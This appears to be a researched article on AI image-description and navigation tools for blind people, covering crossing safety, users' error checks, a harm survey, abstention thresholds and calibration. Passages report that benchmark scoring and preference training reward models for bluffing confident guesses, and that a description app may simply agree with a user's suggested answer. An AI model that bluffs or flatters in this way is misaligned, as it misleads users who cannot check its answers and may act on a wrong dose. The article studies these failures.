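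Traffic is harder to judge. When Valls and colleagues asked models whether a vehicle at a crossing was moving, Qwen-VL had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of 0.50, no better than guessing. A parked car and a moving one can look identical in a single image, so an app that answers from a photograph faces the same problem. The answer may also be out of date by the time it arrives. Gemma-4 took 2.5 seconds to answer all the questions about an image, and Qwen-VL took 24 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian signal to change.

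Video shows motion that still images lack, but models may not make good use of it. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell from short clips, filmed from a pedestrian's viewpoint, if that pedestrian intended to cross. Without special training, the models did moderately better than guessing and showed limited understanding of traffic. Predicting whether a pedestrian intends to cross is also a different task from judging whether crossing is safe.

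The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) lists a study that used GPT-4V to assess the risk of crossing streets for blind pedestrians. *VIABench* (2026) uses video from blind people to test, among other things, whether models can keep a walker within a crossing. *VLAN* (2026) found that models have substantially more trouble giving non-visual guidance than ordinary route descriptions, because non-visual guidance requires distances in steps, clock-face directions and clear statements of risk.

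*StreetNav* (2023) compared its system with BlindSquare, a GPS app, by having blind people walk at a real intersection. But StreetNav relied on street cameras, which phone apps can't access at most intersections.

None of these studies had blind people cross a road in traffic guided by a general vision-language model. Such a trial would be hard to justify ethically, so the evidence on whether to rely on these models at crossings is still indirect. On present evidence, a model that cannot tell from a picture whether a car is moving should not be used to decide when to step off the kerb.

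None of these studies describes an injury to a blind pedestrian caused by an AI description. This is weak evidence of safety, because they mostly used recorded or simulated scenes, and in the live-video study researchers were present to prevent accidents. The studies could not have shown whether anyone has been hurt while using such a tool alone.

### Systems built for walking

*A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision*, an announcement from Harvard's engineering school, describes Mobilio, a phone app that works differently from a general chatbot. A model labels the parts of each camera image as pavement, road, crossing or another surface. Its developers trained it on pictures taken by pedestrians because models trained on views from cars often mislabel pavements. The app combines these labels with data from GPS, motion sensors and, on phones that have it, LiDAR,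 which measures distance with laser light.

Mobilio guides the walker mainly with beeps that seem to come from the left or right, and adjusts them according to how accurately she follows. She wears the phone on her chest and listens through headphones that leave her ears uncovered. All processing happens on the phone, so guidance does not depend on a remote server.

This design prevents some of the errors that general models make, such as announcing a wet-floor sign that isn't there, because the system only labels surfaces and beeps. It can still mistake road for pavement, and a wrong beep is even harder for the user to question than a wrong sentence. It also can't read out a shop's name or explain why the path is blocked.

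Nature Asia's *Engineering* (2026) summarises a test in which nine blind and five visually impaired people used a white cane, once with Mobilio and once with Google Maps. On an outdoor path, Mobilio cut the average time by 13% and the number of spoken corrections by about 72%. On an obstacle course, participants touched their surroundings 41% less often with Mobilio but took about 17% longer. Fewer collisions may justify the slower walking, although the slower pace could also explain some of the reduction. Harvard SEAS adds that Mobilio was about as reliable as a human guide at getting people to the destination without major errors.

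These results are better than those of any general model tested with blind walkers in the studies above, but they come from 14 people on prepared routes. Google Maps is a weak comparison because it does not detect obstacles. Neither account reports a test against a live-video assistant or in varied weather.

Sensors can also fail. *NaviNote* (2026) tested an app that guides people by tracking the phone's position. One participant stopped about two metres short of the destination because the tracking had drifted. Another reached a similar object nearby and mistook it for the right one. Still, 14 participants found the comparison app, TapTapSee, insufficient for navigation. Some said they had to keep taking photographs and received directions only by chance.

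### What the cane and guide dog still do

The Mobilio participants kept their canes. A cane touches the ground ahead and gives immediate feedback about kerbs, steps and obstacles, without relying on a camera, a battery or an AI model. It may find the edge of a flight of steps that an AI tool missed, and sweeping it may show that a barrier the tool described is not there.

A guide dog steers around obstacles and stops at crossings. Like a cane, it leaves its owner free to listen. Zandi and colleagues consider this a major reason both have outlasted many electronic aids, since blind people use echoes and the sound of parallel traffic to keep their bearings. Constant commentary can mask those sounds.

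Neither aid can read a sign, name a building or work out a new route around roadworks, and AI descriptions are most useful for these jobs. In corridors, where they had their canes, some participants in the live-video study seldom asked ChatGPT about obstacles and instead asked where the lifts and signs were. One of them, a blind man who combined its descriptions with what he could hear, said such tools are "never going to replace good old-fashioned human mobility skills".

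The cane gives less protection against other AI errors. It checks the ground, so it can miss a low branch or a sign at head height, and someone who relies on an AI tool to detect these has no second check before hitting one. It also can't show that a tool has pointed the user diagonally across a junction, because the road feels the same underfoot in either direction.

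## How blind users detect errors, and the harm from those they miss

Blind people check AI descriptions in many ways, such as using a cane, shaking a tin, comparing an answer with what they already know, or ringing a phone number that an app has just read to them. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about such checks in September and October 2023. All of them used Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI, which was new at the time, so many of the errors they described came from older software.

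| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, sound or smell | The wrong kind of object | Anything in print | Seconds, if the object is within reach |
| Prior knowledge | An implausible answer | A plausible mistake about something unfamiliar | Almost nothing |
| Another photograph | An error due to blur, glare or framing | A mistake the model makes every time | A minute or more |
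| A rephrased question | An unstable answer | A stable mistake | Another reply to listen to |
| A second app | An error the first app alone makes | An error both apps make | Time, and often a second company receives the picture |
| A sighted person | Most visible errors | Details the person overlooks | Waiting, and loss of privacy |

### Touch, sound and prior knowledge

Alharbi and colleagues interviewed one person who could tell beans from tomatoes by the sound of the tin. Another participant could feel corn on the cob through the cellophane when an app described the packet as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar". Users can catch some errors by smell that they can't catch by touch, such as an app confusing garlic powder with turmeric, but they have to open the jar first. They can't check the strength on a box of celecoxib by sound, touch or smell.

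Blind users catch some errors in print through prior knowledge. Several people had learned to correct common misreadings without thinking, such as "dot corn" for "dot com". Someone who used Be My AI in a familiar bar noticed that it listed brands the bar did not sell. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study in which 11 blind people logged 363 conversations with Be My AI, a participant asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad and heard "February 2024", but knew the salad could not be that old. However, the same study found that a few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave control panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check.

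*More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026), an interview study of 19 blind and low-vision people, found the same weakness in relying on prior knowledge to catch errors. One participant caught a measurement error only because of expertise in the subject. Prior knowledge therefore offers the least protection when people are unfamiliar with what is in front of them, which is often why they are using the tool.

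Past experience can also make people doubt a correct answer. Be My AI told a school employee that there was a vending machine in the staff room. The employee was suspicious because they had never come across one in a staff room, but a colleague confirmed that it was there.

### Taking another photograph

Another photograph helps most when the first one lacked the necessary information. In *Say It My Way*, extra pictures resolved 66% of cases where the information was missing or unreadable. People also take repeated photographs to test an answer. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*. One of them takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the app if it says "bottle" three times. This guards against an error caused by one bad angle, but not one the model makes from every angle.

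It also takes time, and users may not suspect the model at all. Some of the people Sakib and colleagues interviewed blamed their own camera work when an answer was wrong, and one said, "It's garbage in, garbage out." This is often a reasonable guess, because poor photographs cause many errors. But a user who always blames the photograph will not learn which mistakes the model makes when the photograph is good.

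### Challenging the answer

Be My AI gave one participant in *Say It My Way* a price of $699.90 for a dog bed in a supermarket. The participant asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?" and the app corrected its answer. But the user had supplied the right price, and *Say It My Way* notes that the app may have agreed without reprocessing the picture. Models often accept users' incorrect claims, so the app might also have agreed if the bed really had cost $699.90.

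A user who asked for the price again one digit at a time would avoid suggesting an answer, but a repeated answer may still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked language models the same difficult science and mathematics questions 50 times and found that a model could repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

Sometimes the model repeats an error when questioned about it. One participant Alharbi and colleagues interviewed sent Be My AI a photograph taken on a nature trail, and it called the participant's white cane a "hiking pole". When asked whether the object was a hiking pole or a white cane, it again said hiking pole.

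Another participant wanted to give family members a work phone number for emergencies. Be My AI read out an extension, but when the participant rang it to check, the school counsellor answered instead. The call was a strong check because it did not depend on the photograph or the model. Be My AI apologised when told of the mistake. The participant believed such corrections improve the app, but an apology in one conversation does not mean the underlying model has changed.

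### When two apps agree

If two apps disagree, at least one is wrong, but the user may not be able to tell which. When one participant photographed a room, one app described a clock and another described a hat. A second participant knew that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but could not use Seeing AI to check because the buttons had symbols instead of words.

Agreement seems more reassuring, but its value depends on whether the apps tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers are wrong together:

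chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checkers' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both checkers fail on exactly the same items.

In this invented example, two apps each misread the strength on 10% of 1,000 photographs of celecoxib boxes, and the only possible mistake is reading 100 mg as 200 mg or the reverse. The table shows the results when a user runs every photograph through both apps.

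| Errors | Both right | Apps disagree | Both wrong | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 810 | 180 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | 855 | 90 | 55 | 6.0% |
| Fully shared (ρ = 1) | 900 | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |

If two apps make errors independently, a matching answer from the second cuts the risk of a wrong dose from 10% to 1.2%. If they share some of their errors, the risk falls only to 6%, and if they share all of them, it stays at 10%. The user hears two matching answers in each case, so they cannot tell how much the apps' errors overlap.

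Real models seem closer to the middle row than to the top one. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 downloadable vision-language models on questions about pictures. The correlation between two models' scores on the same questions averaged 0.67 for models from the same family and 0.53 for models from different families. Bugaud calculated that the 17 models carried about as much information as three independent ones. Part of the correlation probably arises because some questions are hard for every model, but some photographs are too, because a blurred picture lacks the same detail whichever app receives it.

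Bugaud's correlations show that models fail on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this in 71 language models, using multiple-choice questions without pictures. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. For questions with pictures, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) identifies 11 cases in which three separately trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer while making little use of the image.

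Different apps may use the same model. Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT have all relied on OpenAI's models, so a user who checked one of these apps against another could have been consulting much the same model twice.

A barcode gives more independent evidence because the app looks up a number in a database instead of interpreting the label. One of the people Sakib and colleagues interviewed scans the barcode first and then checks whether the AI description matches. However, ordinary product barcodes don't give the expiry date, and databases have gaps. Someone who had bought an imported drink at a Mexican shop told Alharbi and colleagues that finding the barcode took about six minutes, and that Seeing AI then didn't recognise it.

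### Comparing nine descriptions

Software can make comparing models easier. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that collects three descriptions each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then summarises where they agree and differ. Fifteen blind and low-vision people looked for unreliable claims in descriptions of nine deliberately difficult pictures. They flagged an average of 0.53 claims per picture with a single description and 2.62 with the tool.

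This is a 4.9-fold increase in claims flagged, but participants did not necessarily catch a larger share of the errors, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. Most of the flags were justified. Of the 118 claims participants flagged with the tool, 91 were false or impossible to verify from the picture, and 13 were correct. One participant, for instance, doubted a correct figure for Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

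Users of the tool can still miss errors that the models share. Participants comparing several descriptions relied almost entirely on inconsistencies to find errors, and one said she felt "pretty secure" about points on which all the models agreed. Reading all nine descriptions in full was also too much for 13 of the 15 participants, who had to remember each one while listening to the next.

### Asking a sighted person

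A sighted person can catch errors that every model makes, and can say when a label is hard to read. Blind people often fit such checks into the day. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees sometimes asks a driver from a disability transport service to confirm the colour of a shirt. Others ask only about important matters. Dey and colleagues' interviewees preferred human help with medical and financial information, but this approach requires recognising beforehand which answers could do harm.

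Asking someone to check a bank statement also means showing it to them. One participant found a way to limit this. The participant's father showed where to point the camera on a utility bill so that it captured the amount due but not the account number. (Services that connect users with sighted helpers are covered in a later section.)

Using a second app also puts privacy at risk. Hanuschock and Silverman report that 60% of people who use AI descriptions would prefer AI to a human reader for sensitive information if the tool did not save or share the images. If the tool shared the images with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users would prefer it. The most private way to check a letter may therefore be to photograph it again with an app that runs entirely on the phone, although both descriptions would then come from the same model.

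### How many errors people catch

Interviews show which checks people know about, but not how well the checks work. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured this with 12 blind and low-vision people at home. Each participant received 15 grocery items, including regular and diet cola, two flavours of sparkling water and a carton of chicken broth. They photographed each item, heard a label from a test app, and said whether they thought the label was right and how sure they were. They then repeated the whole task.

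The app was right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of its errors, but individual results varied widely. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. They decided faster in the second round, taking 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8.

Most of the missed errors probably involved items that felt alike. One participant did not notice that the app had mislabelled a can of sparkling water until it called both cans apricot. When the app misidentified diced tomatoes as chicken broth, the error was easier to catch because broth moves more freely in its container.

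The checks were still useful. About 86% of the labels participants accepted were correct, compared with 76% of all labels, and participants rejected fewer than one correct label each on average. Their confidence was a much weaker guide to whether a label was correct. They were certain or very certain about 90% of the correct labels they accepted and 84% of the wrong ones, so keeping only the accepted labels they were sure about would have raised the proportion of correct ones by less than one percentage point.

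Eight of the 12 participants did not find it hard to identify errors, even though the group missed about half of them. Users get no sign when they miss an error, so they can easily overestimate how many they catch. This may also explain why many do not check the apps' answers. Participants discussed 20 cases of a person regularly using a particular app, and in nine they said they never verified its answers.

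The test was easier than everyday life in some ways, because participants had heard the list of items in advance and the researchers asked them to judge every label. But the test app was a small object recogniser that gave short labels, not a vision-language model. A longer description offers more details to compare with touch or memory, but it can also contain more errors. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a current vision-language model. In the diary study, participants reported high trust even though many answers were wrong, which suggests that overconfidence persisted with the newer technology.

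### Harm reported in a national survey

The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* surveyed 1,735 adults in the United States between 1 July and 15 October 2025. In August 2026, Hanuschock and Silverman published a further analysis of the 622 respondents who used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud. The table shows how many of them said an AI mistake had hurt them.

| Users of AI descriptions | Number | Reported a harmful mistake | Share |
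|---|---|---|---|
| Blind or low-vision | 290 | 61 | 21.0% |
| Sighted, with another disability | 168 | 14 | 8.3% |
| No disability | 164 | 15 | 9.1% |

One person used AI to read the directions on a tube of skin medication, and it returned "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." The mistake was obvious because the user was holding a tube, and they now confirm such information with another person.

Another respondent used AI to read and complete tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. The AI gave wrong information that "would have caused serious tax filing mistakes", but the respondent checked it with a human first. In both cases, the user caught the error before acting on it.

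### Does being unable to check explain the gap?

Blind and low-vision users were 12 percentage points more likely to report harm than the two sighted groups combined. The sampling error was about six points either way, so the gap is too large to attribute to chance. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that these users may report more harm because they cannot visually confirm a description. They also note that they may rely on AI for riskier tasks, such as reading financial or medical information.

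But blind and low-vision users have many more chances to encounter a harmful mistake. Of these users, 51% used AI descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of the sighted users. They were also more likely to use AI to read text (93% compared with 60%), a task with one of the highest error rates in the diary study.

A simple calculation shows how much frequency could matter. If every use has the same small chance *q* of a harmful mistake, the share of people who experience at least one in *n* uses is:

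share harmed = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In the sighted groups together, 29 of 332 people (8.7%) reported harm. For that share to rise to 21%, with the same risk per use, people would need to use the tool about 2.6 times as often:

ln(1 − 0.210) / ln(1 − 0.087) ≈ 2.6

The actual difference in use was probably larger. If daily use is counted as once a day, weekly use as once a week and anything less as once a month, blind and low-vision people used the tools roughly four times as often as sighted people. This estimate is crude, partly because the published percentages for sighted users add up to 110%. But it suggests that frequency alone could explain the whole gap, even if each use were no more dangerous for a blind person than for a sighted one.

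Being unable to check may still cause harm. Blind users may avoid some harm by taking more care, and may not report other harm because they never discovered the error. A fairer comparison would match blind and sighted people who use the tools equally often for the same tasks, and would verify the answers independently. The survey could not do this well because only about 30 of its sighted users used AI descriptions every day. The analysis also does not separate the harms by app or model.

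### Captions and hearing

Deaf and hard-of-hearing people have a similar problem with automatic captions, because they may be unable to check the captions against the speech. In the same survey, 13 of the 54 deaf or hard-of-hearing caption users (24%) reported a harmful mistake. So did 57 of 473 hearing users with other disabilities (12%) and 14 of 315 nondisabled users (4%). One caption user saw the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony.

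These figures fit the idea that people suffer more harm when they cannot check the original, but here too the difference may partly reflect how often people used the tool. Among deaf and hard-of-hearing users, 54% used captions daily, compared with 20% of hearing users. Hearing people with disabilities also reported harm almost three times as often as nondisabled people, which being unable to hear cannot explain. They may depend on captions for other reasons, such as difficulty processing speech.

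Users as a whole rated descriptions as more accurate than captions.

| Rating | AI descriptions | AI captions |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely accurate | 8% | 4% |
| Mostly accurate | 57% | 53% |
| Somewhat accurate | 29% | 42% |
| Not at all accurate | 1% | 1% |
| Not sure | 4% | Not reported |

These ratings do not show that descriptions are more accurate than captions. Most caption users can hear, so they notice when the captions differ from the speech. Nearly half of the description users are blind or have low vision, and they miss many of their tools' mistakes.

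The difference between disabled and nondisabled users' ratings is consistent with this explanation. Disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to rate descriptions as mostly accurate (59% against 52%), but less likely to rate captions that way (50% against 59%). About 63% of the disabled description users were blind or had low vision, whereas about 90% of the disabled caption users could hear. However, Hanuschock and Silverman do not give separate accuracy ratings for blind or deaf users. Blind users may also rate descriptions highly because the alternative is often no description.

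## When a system should express doubt or decline to answer

Blind users miss many of the mistakes in AI descriptions, so a tool that withheld its doubtful answers could spare them some harm. But declining also leaves the user without an answer. Whether the tool should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a right answer is worth *B* to the user, a wrong one costs her *L*, and abstaining counts as zero. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected value of giving it is:

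pB − (1 − p)L

This is greater than zero, and answering is therefore better than abstaining, when:

p > L / (B + L)

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

If a wrong shirt colour does about as much harm as a right one does good, *B* and *L* are both 1 and the tool should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong dose is 99 times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 99 / 100, or 99%. The figure of 99 is invented, but halving it lowers the threshold only to 98%. In the earlier example of a blurred celecoxib label, the model gave "200" a probability of 53.5%, which is above the threshold for the shirt colour but far below the one for the dose.

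A tool may need different evidence thresholds for different answers to the same question. For example, it should require stronger evidence to say that cheese has no mould than to say that it has some, because missing mould does more harm than wrongly reporting it.

Abstaining is rarely free. If it costs the user *c*, answering is better when:

p > (L − c) / (B + L)

The table applies this formula to three invented cases.

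| Question | B | L | Cost of abstaining | Answer only above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a shirt, nobody else at home | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Strength of a medicine, pharmacist a phone call away | 1 | 99 | 1 | 98% |
| Strength of a medicine, user will otherwise pick a box at random | 1 | 99 | 49 | 50% |

In the last case, she chooses randomly between two boxes if the system abstains, so abstaining has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 99 = −49. The threshold falls to 50%, the chance that her guess is right. More generally, if the user will otherwise act on a source that is right with probability *q*, the threshold is *q*. Declining to read a label protects her only if she then uses something more reliable than the model.

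### Scoring that rewards guessing

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *L* is then zero, so the threshold is zero too, and a model maximises its expected score by always guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers optimise their models for such tests and so teach them to bluff. Nine of the ten popular tests it examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

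*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it answered more than three-quarters of the questions wrongly. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but it received no credit for abstaining in its accuracy score.

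The part of the argument about facts that appear only once in the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday, has little bearing on reading a label. The point about scoring does apply to photographs. If a test includes an illegible label and gives no credit for "I cannot tell", a model can score on that question only by guessing the dose.

Human ratings may have the same effect, as the diary study's researchers suspected. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that models trained on such ratings learn raters' preference for confident, fluent answers. Moon compared successive training stages of four open models. After the stage in which the models learned from comparisons of better and worse replies, their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions (confidence minus accuracy) was 9.3 percentage points higher than before.

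It is less clear how much hallucination comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. The distinction matters for reading labels because better scoring cannot make illegible print legible, though it can teach a model to decline to read it.

### Accurate models and cautious ones

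Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* penalises wrong guesses. The test has 6,000 factual questions in six subject areas. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all the questions it did not answer correctly.

If two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly, but this rate is 60% for one and 5% for the other, the first would give wrong answers to 24% of all the questions and the second to 2%.

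A low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model useful. When GPT-6 Astra led the overall ranking, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declines most of the questions. The next lowest rates were 12% and 13%. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 67%, but neither it nor GPT-6 Astra had one of the three lowest hallucination rates.

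These figures come from a test of factual knowledge that contains no photographs. A model that declines to guess an obscure date may still guess a blurred digit, so a blind user cannot use the ranking to find the app that is most cautious about labels.

### Telling the model the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. For a confidence threshold *t*, a right answer would gain 1 point, "I don't know" would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose t / (1 − t) points. The penalty would be 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%.

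In one test, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. Two other studies found that models responded even less to penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes leading models as effectively "penalty-blind", and *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as penalties rose. Telling them to decide based on their own stated confidence made almost no difference.

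A model can abstain more often without getting better at judging when it should. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models, with three to eight billion parameters each, on short factual questions. At a stated confidence threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, however, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold, which had little effect even when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was right.

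A developer who adds "answer only if you are 99% sure" to an app's instructions should not expect 99% of the answers to be right. Training works better than such an instruction. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for a mistake, and larger penalties made the models more cautious. However, models trained for one penalty did better than a single model trained to adjust to several, and a description tool needs different levels of caution for shirts and medicines. Developers could also estimate the chance that an answer is right and have separate software compare it with the threshold for the task.

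### Estimating the chance of being right

The table lists the main kinds of estimate.

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model's scores for each possible next token | A probability for each token in the reply |
| Self-rating | The answer, and a further question asking whether it is right | The probability the model gives to "yes" |
| Agreement | Two or more separate answers to the same question | Same or different |
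| Semantic entropy | Several answers, grouped by meaning | A number that is zero when all the answers mean the same |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | A risk score between 0 and 1 |

Token probabilities take little extra computation because the model already produces them, but they reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. The probabilities can be equally low when a model is choosing between "capsules" and "tablets" as when it is choosing between "100" and "200", though only the second case reflects uncertainty about the dose. A strong language prior can also give a wrong number a high probability. Chen and colleagues point out that an app built on another company's model may not receive these probabilities.

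Using a model's self-ratings to choose which questions it declines can work better than letting the model decide. For every 100 questions they declined, Moon's models lost about seven more right answers than they would have if self-ratings had been used to choose the same number of questions. This advantage varied between models and depended on how Moon graded the answers.

Kalai and colleagues tested the simplest form of agreement, in which each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers were consistent. The system gave the first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't. The table gives the percentage of 4,326 SimpleQA questions in each category. The percentage of wrong answers is calculated as the accuracy minus the published score that deducts one point for each wrong answer.

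| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models but only one-third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers from every model, so each would score higher on accuracy without it. Even with the check, a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong. The questions were about obscure facts, and the rates for labels could be quite different.

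Semantic entropy uses more answers and ignores differences in wording. Software groups the answers by meaning and calculates:

H = −Σ p(m) ln p(m)

Here p(m) is the share of answers with meaning *m*. Suppose a model reads a celecoxib label ten times. If eight readings mean 100 mg, whether written as "100 mg" or "one hundred milligrams", and two mean 200 mg, *H* is 0.50. An even split between the two doses gives 0.69, and ten matching readings give 0. Chen and colleagues cite research by Kuhn and colleagues that found that grouping answers this way gives a more meaningful measure of uncertainty than token probabilities do.

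Both agreement and semantic entropy fail when a model makes the same mistake every time. If blur makes the 1 in "100 mg" look like a 2 and all ten readings are "200 mg", the entropy is zero even though the dose is wrong. Ten readings also take more computation than one, and may take longer.

### Predicting an error before the reply

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's errors before it had produced a word. They trained probes, small neural networks that read the model's internal activations. One probe used only the image encoder's output, another used the language model's activations at the last part of the picture, and a third used those at the last word of the question, where the model has combined the picture with the question.

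The researchers asked eight open models 10,000 questions about pictures, taken from six existing tests. GPT-4 labeled a reply as hallucinated if it invented something or contradicted the correct answer, so misreadings could count too. Its labels matched the consensus of three human experts in 97% of 200 cases.

The study's main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad reply gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes at the end of the question reached between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven of the eight models, while probes that used only the image encoder averaged 0.69.

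A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. At the cut-off that best balanced missed errors against false alarms, the probe for Molmo 7B caught 80% of hallucinations, and 54% of its warnings were right. Molmo hallucinated on about 12.7% of the questions, so for every 1,000 questions the probe would catch roughly 102 hallucinations, miss 25, and raise 86 false alarms.

| | Bad reply | Good reply | Total |
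|---|---|---|---|
| Probe gives a warning | 102 | 86 | 188 |
| No warning | 25 | 787 | 812 |
| Total | 127 | 873 | 1,000 |

If an app declined to answer whenever the probe gave a warning, the error rate among the remaining answers would fall from 12.7% to 3.1%, but the app would also withhold 86 good answers. An average error rate of 3.1% is low enough for questions about shirts, but it is about three times the 1% allowed for a question about a dose with a 99% threshold.

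Molmo's probe caught the largest share of hallucinations. The probes for six other models caught 57% to 71%, and about half of their warnings were correct. FastVLM's probe caught only 25%, and 15% of its warnings were correct. Across the eight models, the probes were least reliable on questions about video and the order of events, with an AUROC of 0.46. Users would most need warnings on these questions, because the models answered nearly half of them badly.

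Results on reading text were better, with an AUROC of 0.86, but only 514 of the 10,000 questions involved text. The published catch rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each cut-off using the same questions they tested it on. None of the models had more than 12 billion parameters, and the pictures came from standard tests, not from blind people's phones.

HALP's probe takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, fast enough that a description app could request another photograph before generating a reply, or send a risky question to a stronger model. But like contrastive decoding, the probe requires access to the model's internals, which an app that uses another company's model generally lacks.

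### Calibration

Comparing a confidence estimate with a threshold is meaningful only if the system is calibrated, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The table shows an invented system that is overconfident across 1,000 label readings.

| Stated confidence | Readings | Right | Actual accuracy |
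|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 564 | 94% |
| 90% | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| 60% | 150 | 66 | 44% |

An app that read out doses at a stated confidence of 99% would be wrong six times in 100 instead of once. Its developer could correct the stated confidence levels by replacing 99% with 94%, 90% with 80% and 60% with 44%. No reading would then meet the 99% threshold, so the app should decline to give any doses. It could still answer questions about shirts when its corrected confidence was 94% or 80%.

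Good calibration is not enough either. If the system gave every reading a confidence of 83%, its overall accuracy, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the scores would not help decide which readings to withhold. AUROC measures how well the scores rank good replies above bad ones, but not whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a reply is good.

A correction may also fail on new material. Moon recalibrated models' self-ratings on one set of factual questions, then used those ratings to decide which questions the models should answer in another set. At a 75% threshold, this worked less well than simply giving the models the option to abstain. Photographs could cause the same problem because models are much less accurate on flawed photographs than on clean ones. Confidence levels that a developer set using clean photographs could be far too high for the photographs blind people take.

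### Putting doubt into words

A warning attached to every reply doesn't help the user decide which replies to doubt. In earlier work reviewed by Chen and colleagues, researchers gave blind people warnings that varied with the model's confidence, either in words ("there's a small chance I could be wrong") or as a percentage. Percentages are more exact, because listeners can interpret "a small chance" differently, but they are only as reliable as the model's calibration.

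A single rating also suits a short caption better than a long description. A model might correctly identify a bar chart but misread its highest price, and the user could not tell from one rating for the whole description which part to check.

Blind people disagree about confidence ratings. Some of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed thought ratings would save time by letting them dismiss poor results. Others expected the extra information to interrupt what they were doing. A tool could satisfy both groups by staying brief when its confidence is well above the threshold for the task and giving details only when its confidence is near or below that threshold.

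A system can express doubt without giving a percentage by presenting several candidate descriptions. Chen and colleagues built a tool that compared nine descriptions of a picture. It could insert the alternatives into one description ("the chair is red, pink, or magenta") or summarise where the models agreed and differed, and it could show how many responses supported each version. Of the 15 blind and low-vision participants, 14 preferred variations to a single description, and 11 liked the summary best. Variations also made participants regard the descriptions as less reliable. The study measured which claims participants doubted, but not what they did next. Models also share many of their errors, so agreement between two of three models does not mean a two-thirds chance that they are right.

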